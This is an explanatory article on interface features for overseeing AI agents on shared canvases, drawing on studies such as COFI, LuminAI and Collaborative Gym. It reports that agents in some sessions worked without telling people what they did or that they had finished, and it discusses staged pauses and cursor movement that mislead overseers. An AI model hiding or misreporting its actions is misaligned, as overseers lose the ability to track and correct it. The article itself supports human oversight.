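# Turn Indicators, Contribution Labels and Pause Points in Interfaces for Working with AI

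## What are turn indicators, contribution labels and pause points?

Turn indicators, contribution labels and pause points are features of interfaces in which a person and an AI system work on the same thing, such as a drawing, a text, a page layout or a booking. A turn indicator is a visible or audible signal of who is currently acting or leading. A contribution label shows who made a change, what type of change it was, or both. A pause point is a defined moment when the AI stops so that the person can inspect, correct, approve or refuse; designers also call it an interaction point, a checkpoint or a confirmation point. These features matter more now that many such systems are agents, which can do a lot between human instructions. An agent carries out a task in several steps by using tools or editing files, pages or a canvas.

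A designer and an AI agent are making a concert poster on a shared canvas. When the designer asks the agent to tidy the lettering, a turn indicator moves to the headline. It is a coloured cursor with the agent's name on it and the words "adjusting headline" beside it. When the cursor moves on, it leaves a contribution label, a small tag that reads "agent: refined the headline". Later the designer asks the agent to finish the poster and deliver it. The agent exports the file, drafts an email to the client and stops at a pause point, showing a preview with one button to send and one to go back. The pause point comes just before sending the email, the only step in the job that the designer cannot undo.

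Products of this kind are already on sale. Fast Company's *Figma's new agentic design tool is like getting an ultra-fast coworker* describes an agent in Figma, a widely used design program, that edits single elements on the canvas; a team can run several agents at once alongside its human members. The agent moved from beta to general release on 6 October 2026, according to News Wire's *Figma's AI agent is live, what NZ website buyers should ask* (2026).

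Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, built a Figma plugin whose agent can perform 38 basic operations, such as creating a rectangle. A floating character marks where the agent is working and shows a short progress message. Ten professional designers tried it, and the character and the visible steps helped them follow the work. But this first version could not tell the designers' edits from its own, so it sometimes misread or reversed what they had just done, and they grew reluctant to step in. A record of who did what is therefore useful to the agent as well as to the person reading the canvas.

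### What a person must be able to do

Designers use these patterns partly for convenience and partly for human oversight, which is the supervision of an AI system by a person who can understand what it does and has the authority to change or stop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it similarly as supervision by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence the system's operations or effects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight is deliberate, so somebody has to hold the job, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

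Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. Within monitoring, they distinguish detecting a cue from interpreting it, since a person can see something flicker on a screen without knowing what it means. To carry out this loop, someone working at a canvas must be able to notice, understand, judge and intervene.

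Suppose the agent changes the date of the concert while tidying the poster's text. The designer has to notice that the text block is different, understand that the agent altered a fact as well as the spacing, and judge that the new date is wrong. Then she has to restore the old date or stop the agent before the email goes out. If she fails at any of these steps, the client gets the wrong date.

A turn indicator mainly helps the designer notice where something is happening and gives them a chance to step in while the work is still under way. A contribution label helps them understand a change afterwards by naming its author and kind. A pause point helps them judge and intervene by giving them time to look and a control that works. None of these patterns supplies the judgement itself. For example, the designer knows that the concert is on the 15th, but the interface does not show it.

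Sterz and colleagues set a stricter standard. They consider an overseer effective only if that person has causal power (an available action that averts the risk), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to choose that action), self-control and fitting intentions. A mere observer lacks causal power, as does a person with what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. On the poster job, a "cancel" button that appeared after the email had left would be a pseudo-option. Self-control fails when the work is so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders, and fitting intentions fail when the overseer does not care to do the job properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which deals specifically with user interfaces, also lists sustained motivation and engagement as a requirement, alongside understanding and control. Turn indicators,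 labels and pauses directly affect epistemic access and causal power. Their effect on attention and motivation is much less certain, and a badly placed pause could well make both worse.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains a similar list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, halt the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. The article covers only high-risk AI systems, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary poster tool, but it is still a fair guide to what lawmakers expect an overseer to be able to do.

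The designer in the example is making the poster and supervising the agent at the same time. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, "user" and "overseer" are roles, and one person can hold both, though the two may not be compatible in practice.

### COFI: a vocabulary from before today's agents

Most terms for describing shared work with an AI come from research on co-creative systems, in which a person and an AI both contribute to one creative product. Some researchers call these systems "mixed-initiative" because either side can start an action or take over the lead. The fullest set of terms is COFI, the Co-Creative Framework for Interaction design. Rezwana and Maher (2022) assembled it in *Designing Creative AI Partners with COFI* from the literature on human collaboration, groupware and computational creativity. It has one branch for how the collaborators interact and another for what they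 do to the product.

*Participation style* is either turn-taking, where one side waits for the other to finish, or parallel, where both contribute at the same time. *Task distribution* is whether the two sides share the same task, as when designer and agent both lay out the poster, or divide it, as when the designer picks a mood and the agent draws the picture. Neither component determines the other, since the two sides can also take turns on a shared task. Rezwana and Maher also record whether each side's initiative is planned or spontaneous, and whether the AI mimics the person.

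COFI divides *communication* into three channels. A person can address the AI intentionally, through buttons, text, voice or gesture. A person also gives off information unintentionally, through gaze, posture or facial expression, which a system may or may not detect. The AI can communicate to the person through text, voice, images, touch or bodily movement. Rezwana and Maher deliberately exclude changes to the shared product, because every shared product conveys that much. If the agent moves a headline, the designer may draw her own conclusions, but the move counts as communication in COFI only if a cursor, a tag or a line of text accompanies it. Turn indicators and contribution labels therefore belong to the channel from AI to person. A pause point needs communication in both directions, since the person has to be able to answer.

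*Contribution type* describes what a contribution does to the product. Rezwana and Maher explain the four types with a drawing of a tree. Drawing the tree is "create new", adding a branch is "extend", turning a branch into a flower is "transform", and adding detail to the branch is "refine". The tag on the poster's headline uses the last of these terms. Another component, similarity, distinguishes "pleasing" agents, which stay close to the person's ideas, from "provoking" ones, which depart from them.

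Rezwana and Maher then applied COFI to 92 systems published between 1996 and 2021, in fields including music, drawing, dance and game design.

| Component | How the 92 systems divide |
|---|---|
| Participation style | 89.1% turn-taking; 10.9% parallel |
| Task distribution | 75% divided; 25% same task |
| Timing of initiative | 86.8% planned; 13.2% spontaneous |
| Intentional communication, person to AI | 69.6% direct manipulation only, such as buttons and sliders; 21.7% none |
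| Communication, AI to person | 82.6% none; the rest text, speech, visuals or movement |
| Contribution type of the AI | 59.8% "create new" only; 10.9% "create new" and "refine"; 5.4% "refine" only |

Of the 92 systems, 67 fell into one cluster when grouped by similarity. In these systems, the person and the AI take planned turns, and the AI generates something new that follows the person's lead but has no channel for communicating back. Sixteen were "advisory" systems, which also evaluate the person's work. The other nine were improvisers that play or dance alongside the person.

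These figures are approximate. Two coders independently coded a quarter of the systems and agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), and then one coder did the rest. They worked from published descriptions, so they would have counted a system as having no status messages if its creators never wrote about them. The 82.6% may therefore be somewhat too high, though it would take a great many unmentioned messages to change the overall result.

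The bigger limitation is that the counts describe co-creative systems from before today's agents. In one of these systems, CollabDraw, a user sketches with an AI and clicks a single button to submit a drawing and end the turn. The user doesn't need a turn indicator, because the AI moves only after that click. The first Figma agent of Son and colleagues, by contrast, could go through up to ten cycles of reasoning, acting and checking after one spoken request, so a person watching it has reason to wonder what it is doing and when it will stop. A few of the older systems were exceptions, such as Shimon, a marimba-playing robot that exchanges gestures with a human musician to signal turns and beats. Rezwana and Maher expected their clusters to change with the technology.

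COFI's vocabulary is less dated than its numbers. *Incipit* (2026), a paper on a tool for literary writing, still cites COFI when describing the tool's design. The model offers candidates and structure, and the writer can accept, edit, replace or reject them.

### What happens inside a turn

COFI records whether a system takes turns but gives less detail about what a turn consists of. *An Interaction Framework for Studying Co-Creative AI* (Guzdial and Riedl, 2019), an earlier framework, is more useful for that. It sorts what each partner can do into three groups. Artifact actions change the product directly, as when the agent resizes the headline. Other actions happen during a turn but don't change the product, as when the agent explains why it chose a typeface. Non-turn actions happen outside a partner's own turn, as when the designer zooms in on the poster while the agent is working, or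 the agent learns from the designer's edits while she makes them. The framework also covers who goes first, how turns begin and end, which partner controls that, and what ends the whole interaction.

A turn indicator marks the boundaries of a turn. A contribution label attaches to an artifact action. A pause point is a rule about how the agent's turn ends, in this case before the email. Stopping the agent halfway through its turn is a non-turn action, so a designer who can act only in her own turn can't do it. Guzdial and Riedl left it as an open research question whether the user should be able to interrupt the AI. That may be a matter of taste in a drawing game, but oversight seems to require it.

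### A wider design space, tested in pieces

The range of designs has grown considerably since COFI. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) reviews 134 papers from leading human-computer interaction conferences, found by a search that ran to August 2024. Of these, 106 described a system in enough detail to classify how much initiative the AI took. The review classified 18 systems as passive, 34 as reactive, 12 as semi-active, 9 as proactive and 33 as co-operative.

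The boundaries between these classes are unclear. The review first defines semi-active systems as those that start an action under specific conditions, and later as those that give support when a user requests it, which is close to its definition of passive. Comparing the counts with COFI's can't establish a trend either, because the two samples were drawn in different ways. The review does show that designers now have many more options. It describes control by its locus (who holds the authority to decide), its dynamics (whether that authority is fixed or shifts during the work) and its granularity (whether the person steers the overall plan or single actions). It also lists twelve kinds of control mechanism. Several resemble the patterns on the poster: histories that let a writer review what the AI contributed, colour-coding for AI-written text, controls for intervening while a process runs,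 and buttons to accept or reject a suggestion.

A list of mechanisms does not show that they work, especially in combination. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers typically study factors such as interaction design and explainability in isolation. Turn indicators, contribution labels and pause points are also rarely tested together, although a product like the poster tool would contain all three.

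When researchers change several features at once, it can be impossible to tell which change caused an effect. Guzdial and Riedl discuss two studies of an editor for *Super Mario Bros.* levels. Between the first study and the second, the research team added a button to undo the AI's last turn, let users ask study staff to explain the AI's last action, removed the option of playing the level during one's turn, and replaced the AI with one that learned from the user. People in the second study kept on average 15% more of the AI's changes and reported 15% less frustration. The cause may have been the undo button, the new AI, or the combination of the two, since each click on "undo" also gave the AI information about what the user disliked.

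Readers therefore have to judge the evidence for each pattern separately. A study in which designers reliably spot the agent's cursor doesn't establish whether they would catch a wrong date before pressing send.

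## Do people understand a signal of whose turn it is?

People can see a turn indicator and still not understand it. In a 2017 study, a dancing AI character turned red when it was leading and blue when it was following. Only two of the 11 people who danced with it worked out what the colours meant while dancing. People manage turns smoothly with one another, but they do so with cues that a coloured figure on a screen doesn't provide.

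### How people take turns in conversation

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) studied recordings of ordinary conversations and found that one person speaks at a time for most of a conversation. Overlaps are common but brief, and a new speaker often starts with no gap. Speakers work out the order and length of turns as they go, whereas a formal debate fixes both in advance.

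Speakers build their turns from units such as sentences, phrases and single words. Listeners can roughly foresee from the start of a unit what it will take to finish it, so they can get ready to speak before the current speaker stops. Sacks and colleagues call each possible ending a "transition-relevance place". When a speaker reaches one, these rules apply in order:

1. If the speaker has selected someone, for example by asking that person a question, the selected person has the right and the obligation to speak next.
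2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may go on.

If the speaker goes on, the same rules apply at each possible ending until someone else takes over. Suppose the designer of the concert poster is talking to two colleagues. If she asks "Does the date look right to you, Tom?", Tom has to answer. If she says "The date looks small", either colleague may reply, and if neither does, she can add that she will enlarge it.

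The rules also determine how people interpret silence. After the question to Tom, the others hear a silence as Tom's pause and leave it for him to end. After the remark about the small date, a silence is a gap that anyone may close. If nobody closes it, the conversation lapses. These silences may sound the same, but people tell them apart by what came before.

Conversation also has ways to repair mistakes. When two people talk at once, one of them stops early. Someone who raises a problem of understanding can get the turn even after another person has started speaking.

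### What a screen leaves out

These rules of conversation don't carry over directly to moving shapes around a canvas, but they help identify what an interface has to replace.

First, an agent's turn lacks a foreseeable end. A designer can roughly predict when a colleague who is halfway through a sentence will finish, but when an agent moves the first letter of a headline, she can't tell whether two more changes will follow or two hundred. A progress message such as "adjusting headline, then exporting" makes the end somewhat easier to predict.

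Speakers also choose who talks next by naming or looking at them, but a cursor can't look at anyone. A question in a chat panel works well enough when only one person is using the agent, but on a canvas shared by several designers, each may assume the question is for someone else.

Silence is harder to interpret too. If the agent's cursor stops moving, the agent may be analyzing the poster, waiting for an answer, failing to load a font, or finished. The designer often has no preceding sentence to help her interpret the pause.

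Finally, a speaker who hears someone else start talking can stop. An agent can do this only if its software detects what the person is doing. Son and colleagues' first Figma agent couldn't tell the designers' edits from its own, so it had no reliable way to detect that a designer had started a turn.

### LuminAI, the dancer that changed colour

*Turn-Taking with Improvisational Co-Creative Agents* (Winston and Magerko, 2017) tested a turn signal in LuminAI, an interactive dance installation. A depth sensor tracks a person's movements, and a virtual character called VAI dances on a screen beside a projected figure of that person. In LuminAI, taking a turn means taking the lead. Both partners can keep dancing throughout, so this would count as parallel participation under COFI, even though the lead passes between them.

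Participants danced with two versions of VAI. The base version had no separate roles and responded to the person, mostly by copying or varying their movements. In the turn-taking version, VAI's body was blue while it followed, mainly copying the person, and red while it led, mainly performing movements from its database.

About once a second, the software calculated the probabilities of carrying on as before, keeping the same role but trying a different kind of movement to re-engage the person, and switching roles. It used the time VAI had spent in its role and the energy, tempo and size of the person's movements. The longer the person stood still, the more likely VAI was to take the lead. Winston and Magerko recognised that this cue was unreliable, because a dancer who stands still may be giving up the lead or just pausing. In conversation, people can usually tell from the words before a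 silence whether the speaker is giving up the turn or just pausing.

The 11 participants were mostly college students. Each participant tried both versions in short warm-up sessions, then danced with each version for three to seven minutes, in random order. After each session, they filled in a questionnaire and discussed a recording of their dance with the researchers.

Eight participants noticed that the two versions differed, although one mixed them up and thought the turn-taking VAI only copied. Five could tell that the turn-taking VAI behaved differently as leader and as follower. Two understood that red meant leading and blue meant following, and a third worked this out while watching the recording.

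Two participants who answered wrongly misread red in similar ways. One thought red meant that VAI was "thinking" and blue that it "understood" what the person was doing and was therefore following more closely. The other thought red meant hesitance and blue meant confidence and synchronisation. Both were roughly right about blue, when VAI was staying close to them, but they took red as a sign of uncertainty when VAI had in fact taken over. Someone who thinks a partner is hesitating will probably wait or repeat the movement, whereas someone who knows that the partner is leading can follow or try to take the lead back.

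Seven of the 11 participants preferred the base version. Several said that it copied them better or was more responsive, and some felt that the turn-taking VAI ignored them when it led. One said of it, "I'm not sure we were interacting." Five found the turn-taking version more awkward, and the other six saw no difference. The signal may have contributed to this, because a person who misses the change of role can mistake a partner who has started leading for one who has stopped paying attention. But some people may dislike being led by a machine, however clear the signal is. Two participants preferred the turn-taking version because it copied them less.

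Winston and Magerko say that their sample was too small for statistical significance. Even if the 11 participants were a random sample of users, two correct readings would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The sessions were short, so participants may still have been learning how the installation worked. Seven of the 11 also preferred whichever version they danced with second, so some of the preferences may reflect familiarity.

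The study's design is a bigger problem than its size. No group danced with the turn-taking VAI without the colours, or with a different signal, so the results can't separate the effect of a poor signal from that of confusing behaviour. Winston and Magerko also don't report telling participants what the colours meant. The study is therefore evidence that people often fail to guess the meaning of an unexplained colour code in a few minutes, but it doesn't show that they couldn't learn one.

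A later version of LuminAI, described in *Creativity Metrics for a Lead-and-Follow Dynamic in an Improvisational Dance Agent* (Kumar, Long and Magerko, 2020), made it much easier to see who was moving because the person and the agent danced one at a time. When the person's movement scored low on novelty, quality or surprise, the agent tried to lead by performing one of the ten most surprising movements in its database. This version had no colour signal. Seven students compared it with the original system, and neither version was a clear favourite. Six described the lead-and-follow version's movements as short, jerky or inhuman in comparison, and one student said that neither version seemed to be responding.

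Even strict alternation didn't make it obvious who was leading. A dancer could see that it was the agent's turn to move without knowing whether the agent was responding to her or trying to lead her into something new. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding text prompts, highlighting whoever is leading, and restricting the agent to copying or transforming the person's movements when it follows. The last change would make the agent's behaviour a more consistent cue. The technology in both studies is now outdated, and Trajkova and Long (2024) have since presented further design recommendations for LuminAI.

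### Earlier robots and a music system

Winston and Magerko also review turn-taking experiments that predate today's agents but cover signals and behaviour that the LuminAI study didn't isolate.

In a 2010 experiment by Chao and Thomaz, people sorted objects into bins with a robot called Simon. In one condition, the robot's gaze indicated whether it was leading or following. People and robot took more turns in the base condition, which Winston and Magerko interpret as a sign that gaze may reduce confusion over who is leading. This comes closer to testing a turn signal by itself than the LuminAI study does. But the difference was slight, and counting turns measures people's understanding only indirectly.

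In a 2012 study by Chao and Thomaz, people worked with a robot called Simon to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs. In one condition, the robot stopped in the middle of an action if the person seemed to be starting a turn. People were more engaged, the interaction was less awkward and the task took less time than when the robot didn't yield.

For a person supervising an agent, whether the agent yields may matter more than any display of whose turn it is. If the poster agent stops as soon as the designer takes hold of the headline, she can intervene without first interpreting a signal. But this only works if the software recognises her action as the start of a turn. False alarms would also be a nuisance, because an agent that stopped whenever she moved her mouse would struggle to finish the poster.

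The third example shows that even a very simple turn-taking rule may need explaining. MIROR Impro was a music system for children who played instruments connected to a computer. When a child stopped playing, the system played similar music in response, and when the child started again, it stopped. Wallerstedt and Lagerlöf (2011) found that the children were interested in the system but didn't understand how the turn-taking worked without additional instruction.

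### Explicit cues and misleading pauses

*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 papers on artistic systems, published between 2015 and 2023. Around 30% of the papers included comments about how well people understood how the system worked or what they were expected to do. Singh and colleagues advise designers to use explicit descriptions or cues, rather than subtle or ambiguous ones, to show each participant's role and any shift between roles.

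This is sensible advice, but there is less direct evidence for it than the size of the review suggests. Singh and colleagues attribute the misunderstood change from blue to red to both LuminAI studies, but only the 2017 study describes those colours. They have better evidence for explaining a system in general. In one drawing study they review, detailed instructions made people find the system easier to predict, understand and control. In a storytelling study, an agent introduced itself at the start, and most participants then had realistic expectations of it. Neither result shows that people would correctly read a signal in the middle of a task.

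The review also has examples showing that a delay can make an AI seem thoughtful or inattentive, depending on the setting. The storytelling agent waited before each contribution, and users saw it as a teammate thinking about what to write. When the researchers removed the wait, users no longer had that impression. In another study, participants took a social robot's slow replies as a sign that it wasn't listening.

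Singh and colleagues suggest that interface designers use deliberate pauses to simulate thoughtfulness, because an AI with more social presence may earn more trust. This is a bad idea for human oversight. If the poster agent pauses for effect, the designer using it may believe it is still checking the text when it has already finished. She also can't tell a staged delay from a real one, which is one of the few clues that an agent is stuck. The review's safer advice is that interface designers should match signals to their purpose and test them with users first.

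### The states of an agent at work

LuminAI's colours had to distinguish only two roles. An agent that reads files, edits a canvas and sends messages needs an indicator that distinguishes at least five states, because the person can do something different in each.

| State | What the agent is doing | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Examining the canvas, the brief or other files without changing anything | Correct the instructions early, or deny access to a file |
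| Acting | Changing the product, or doing something outside it such as sending a message | Watch, stop the agent, or work on another element |
| Waiting for the person | Holding the task until a particular person answers | Inspect the work, then answer, refuse or give a new instruction |
| Blocked | Failing to make progress because something is missing or broken | Remove the obstacle, skip the step, take over or cancel |
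| Finished | Nothing further without a new instruction | Inspect, accept, undo or ask for more |

On the poster job, the agent starts by reading the client's brief. The designer can still edit the canvas, but if she changes the brief after the agent has read it, she needs to know whether the agent will read it again. Misunderstandings are easiest to correct at this stage because there is no work to undo yet. The indicator should show what the agent is reading, since she may not want it to open every file in the client's folder.

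Once the agent starts moving the lettering on the poster, the indicator has to show where the agent is working and what it is changing, so that the designer can work elsewhere without conflicting edits. She also needs a stop control that works in the middle of a step. After she uses it, the display should list the changes the agent completed, because a half-edited poster is easy to mistake for a finished one.

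Then the agent needs a particular font and can't find it. It is blocked, and the designer's approval alone won't help. She has to install the font, choose another or tell the agent to leave the text as it is. If the agent starts looking for a substitute by itself, it is no longer blocked, and the indicator should change to show that. Otherwise she may leave the problem for later, thinking the agent is idle, while it resets the whole poster in a different typeface.

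The agent waits for the designer to approve the email before sending it to the client. This is the closest match to the first rule of conversation, in which a speaker selects who goes next. The label "Waiting" is too vague, because it could also describe an agent waiting for a file to load. "Waiting for Maria to approve the email" is better because it identifies the person and the decision. The name is especially useful on a shared canvas, because everyone else can see that the turn isn't theirs.

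When the email has gone, the agent is finished, which should mean only that it has ended its turn, not that the work is correct. A green tick beside the word "finished" could mislead the designer into thinking that the poster's contents have been checked.

Without a good indicator, most of these states look alike, because the canvas doesn't change when the agent is reading, waiting, blocked or finished. If the designer mistakes "waiting" for "finished", she may go home with the email unsent. If she mistakes "blocked" for "reading", she may wait for progress that will never come. If she mistakes "acting" for "reading", she may think she has time to correct an instruction that the agent is already carrying out.

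Labelling five states with words is a better starting point than colour-coding them. Colour can still draw attention to a change, but many shared canvases already use it to show whose cursor is whose. The interface should also base the state it shows on what the software is doing, such as whether a file is open for editing or an email is being sent. An agent's message that it has finished is weaker evidence, because the message can be wrong.

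### What tests with newer agents add

More visible signals can tire users. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back*, an article by the developers of a prototype agent, describes a system that adjusts how prominent the agent is. The system adds explanations and approval steps when the task looks risky or the user seems unsure, and later removes them. Some testers welcomed the guidance, but others found the most visible setting exhausting. One tester wanted to see the agent's plan before it acted but disliked having to approve everything.

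Several testers didn't notice the adjustments until the developers pointed them out. The developers take this as a sign that the adjustments can feel seamless. That may be fair as a point about convenience, but unnoticed changes are worrying for supervision. A designer used to seeing an approval step before each email could miss that the system has removed it. The article doesn't say how many people took part, so we can't tell how common these reactions are.

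The evidence on the floating character in Son and colleagues' canvas is more encouraging, but the designers saw it together with progress messages and the agent's individual steps. Neither that study nor the prototype is a controlled test of a turn indicator alone.

Such a test would give two groups the same agent and the same task but hide the indicator from one group. At unannounced moments, the researchers would pause the task and ask each person what the agent was doing and what they could do about it. They would also occasionally block the agent and time how long people took to notice. Asking people afterwards whether the indicator was helpful would be much easier but could miss misunderstandings, since the LuminAI participant who took red to mean "thinking" might well have said yes.

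## Should the person and the AI take turns or work at the same time?

Taking turns makes it easy to see who caused a change, but the person has to wait while the AI works. Working at the same time lets the person correct a mistake early, but makes it harder to tell who changed what. People tend to like being free to step in at any time, but the studies that show this measured how people rated the work and the experience, not how many of the AI's errors people caught.

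Suppose the poster agent is laying out the concert poster in three sizes and gets the date wrong in the first. If the designer and the agent take strict turns, she gets the canvas back with the wrong date on all three posters. But she knows that the agent made every change since her last click, so a single undo command can remove its whole turn. If she works alongside the agent, she may spot the date on the first poster and fix it before the agent copies it to the others. But she may also have moved the venue and recoloured the headline by then, which makes it unclear what "undo the agent's turn" should remove. The agent may also be following a plan that her edits have made out of date.

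A system can let people choose between taking turns with the AI and working at the same time. *AI Drawing Partner* (Davis and Rafner, 2025) describes a drawing agent that shares a canvas with the user, who can draw while the agent draws or wait for it to finish. The case study covers ten sessions by one expert artist, so it shows that offering both is feasible but not how most people would use them.

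### Two comparisons of turns and free timing

Huang, Ning and Cheng (2025), in *LACE*, compared ways of generating images inside Adobe Photoshop. Their system takes snapshots of the artist's canvas, generates images in the background and lets the artist import any of them as a new layer. The artist can keep editing in the meantime, and an imported image doesn't overwrite earlier work. Twenty-one volunteers aged 20 to 27 tried three workflows for up to 15 minutes each:

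- In basic turn-taking, every request produced a new image unconnected to the last one.
- In iterative turn-taking, each image built on the previous result.
- In the hybrid workflow, images also built on previous results, and participants could work in parallel with the AI or take turns with it.

The hybrid workflow scored higher than the other two on ownership and usability. The differences were statistically significant and large by the usual conventions, with effect sizes (r) between 0.56 and 0.73. Ownership here means how much people felt the picture was theirs, not how well they supervised the AI.

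Preferences depended on the task. Participants who had no clear idea of what they wanted, as often happened with a pixel-art city scene, preferred turn-taking because the AI gave them something to start from. Those who had a clear picture in mind preferred the hybrid workflow. This is plausible, since someone with a plan has a reason to keep editing while the AI works, but the evidence is weak. The paper is inconsistent about whether each participant did one of the three tasks or all of them. If each did one, only about seven people did each task.

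The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parallel work either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they combined parallel and hybrid work in one workflow. The interface had no switch between modes, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how much of the time participants worked in parallel. The hybrid workflow also included layers. One participant reported feeling the most ownership in that workflow and mentioned that the layers made it possible to keep the good parts of different images. A turn-taking tool that delivered its images as layers might have done just as well.

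The paper also reverses the figures for earlier systems. It describes 89.1% of 92 systems as parallel and 10.9% as turn-taking, but in Rezwana and Maher's COFI counts, 89.1% are turn-taking and 10.9% are parallel. Readers who rely on the reversed figures will think that parallel work has been tried more often.

In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a person and an agent use a web platform to share a workspace, such as a travel plan or a data-analysis notebook, and can send each other messages. Neither has to wait for the other. The person can watch the screen, but the agent relies on notifications from the software. It receives one when the shared workspace changes, when its own private search results change, when a message arrives, or when nothing has happened for a set time. The agent then sends a message, takes an action or does nothing.

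For the turn-taking version, the researchers removed these notifications and made the person and the agent alternate. A screen overlay blocked the person during the agent's turn. Both versions used the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Twenty professional travel planners tried both free timing and taking turns. Their average satisfaction was 3.95 out of 5 with free timing and 3.55 with turns, a statistically significant difference. They rated the finished plans nearly equally, at 0.84 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fourteen of the 20 preferred free timing. Shao and colleagues report a similar trend among 20 data analysts.

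This result calls for caution. Everyone used the turn-taking version first, so by the second session they had practised with the agent and knew what to expect from it. A split at least as lopsided as 14 to 6 would also occur about one time in nine if people had no preference. The overlay also made the turn-taking unusually strict. Participants may have disliked being locked out more than they disliked taking turns. If so, a stop button might have satisfied many of them.

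In a larger study on the same platform, 99 people completed 150 sessions with agents without having to take turns. The researchers found communication failures in the records of 65% of the sessions. For example, some agents worked without telling the person what they were doing or didn't mention that they had finished. Failures of situational awareness, such as repeating a question the person had already answered, occurred in 40% of the sessions.

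This part of the study had no turn-taking group, so free timing may not have caused these failures. Newer models may also communicate better. But an agent that doesn't report that it has finished is a bigger problem without turns, because in strict alternation the person finds out anyway when she gets control back.

### Writing while the AI comments

Working at the same time as an AI also takes attention. Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, asked 48 people to write a short opinion piece about smartphones in an editor where GPT-4o suggested new wording and added comments. Sixteen people used each of three versions. In the first, suggestions appeared only when the writer pressed a button. In the second, they appeared while the writer was typing. The third did the same but gave the AI a cursor that moved through the text, highlighted a passage and typed the suggestion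 letter by letter. Afterwards, everyone briefly tried the other two versions.

Many writers found the unprompted suggestions efficient because they could fix problems as they wrote. Others lost their train of thought. Some writers also worried that early comments would steer their argument. The AI could see only the words on the page, so it sometimes recommended adding something the writer was already about to add. An AI agent designing a poster could make the same mistake by "correcting" an empty space the designer left for a sponsor's logo.

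The cursor showed people which passage the AI was working on, so they could carry on in another one. But some stopped in the middle of a sentence to see what it would do next, and several felt watched. On a questionnaire about the AI as a partner, the version with simultaneous suggestions and no cursor scored 64.7 on average, compared with 76.3 for the button version and 77.4 for the cursor version. This suggests that a visible cursor can make up for some of the drawbacks of simultaneous work. The evidence is tentative because the groups were small, the researchers made 15 statistical comparisons, and the improvement with the cursor was at the usual threshold for significance.

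A more serious problem is that much of the cursor's movement was staged. Yin et al. watched eight colleagues edit a text and wrote rules to imitate their cursor movements. The cursor correctly showed where a suggestion was about to appear. Between suggestions, it wandered and jittered to give the impression that the AI was reading, while the software simply sent the text to the model. A writer might well assume that the AI had checked a paragraph because the cursor had passed over it.

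The AI in this study could only make suggestions, which the writer accepted or rejected. The study therefore shows how people react to suggestions made while they write, but not how they cope when an AI edits the same text directly.

### Seeing what the other side is doing

People who share a canvas with colleagues need to know who else is there, where they are working and what they are doing. Gutwin and Greenberg call this workspace awareness in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (2002). People around a table get it by glancing at one another, but on a screen the software has to provide it, for example by showing everyone's cursor and highlighting the object each person has selected. People can then anticipate a colleague's next move without asking. Son and colleagues followed this framework when designing the floating character for their Figma agent.

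Awareness is harder to maintain when several people use an AI. According to *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), co-writers often have to leave the shared document to use an AI tool, then bring the results back and explain them to the others. The paper instead proposes an editor where each task given to an agent appears as an object in the document, visible to all collaborators. On the poster job, a colleague could then see that the agent was changing the headline at the designer's request.

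Most of the evidence on the value of a shared view comes from pairs of people. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews several such studies. In one, pairs repaired a bicycle about 25% faster side by side than remotely, and adding video to a remote audio link didn't help significantly. In a puzzle task, partners who could both see the work needed fewer words. When researchers restricted the view, people compensated by describing things in more detail, asking more questions and confirming more often.

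Poelitz and colleagues tested whether people and an AI compensate in the same way. They focused on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share. A "Helper" could see a target pattern of four pieces and told a "Worker" how to build it. The Worker couldn't see the target and had 24 pieces to choose from, many of them similar. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles by text chat. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's progress after each reported move.

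Pairs with the shared view matched the target significantly more often. Pairs without it made more errors but didn't write significantly more. When the person was the Helper and the AI was the Worker, both sides asked for clarification less often without the shared view. They also made fewer repairs (attempts to correct a misunderstanding, such as "I meant the one with three stripes"), even though they needed more.

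The chat records help explain this. In one exchange without a shared view, a person asked the AI whether a piece was right. The AI replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece. People can hardly fix errors they can't see, and the AI tended to accept what they told it without checking, so a collaboration without complaints isn't necessarily successful. If the designer can see only a chat panel, she can infer very little about the poster from the fact that neither she nor the agent has reported a problem.

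Even with a shared view, the AI could lose track of corrections. One person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle because the AI placed the same piece in the wrong orientation. Accuracy also did not improve significantly over the four puzzles.

These results apply to one model, which newer models have surpassed, and a language model classified the messages as clarifications or repairs. The experiment does separate the effect of seeing each step from the effect of timing, because the partners took turns sending messages in both conditions. A snapshot after each move was enough to improve the results, so an interface with strict turns can still benefit from showing each step.

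### What designers did while an agent worked

Son and colleagues studied what happens when an agent's steps are visible and the person is free to act. In their first study, ten designers had 15 minutes to design one section of a web page and 25 minutes to design a whole page. All ten said they could anticipate the agent's next steps. Five noticed while it was working that it had misread the task, and four realised their own instructions had been unclear. One designer said of the visible steps, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Another saw the direction the agent was taking and began collecting reference images for the next section.

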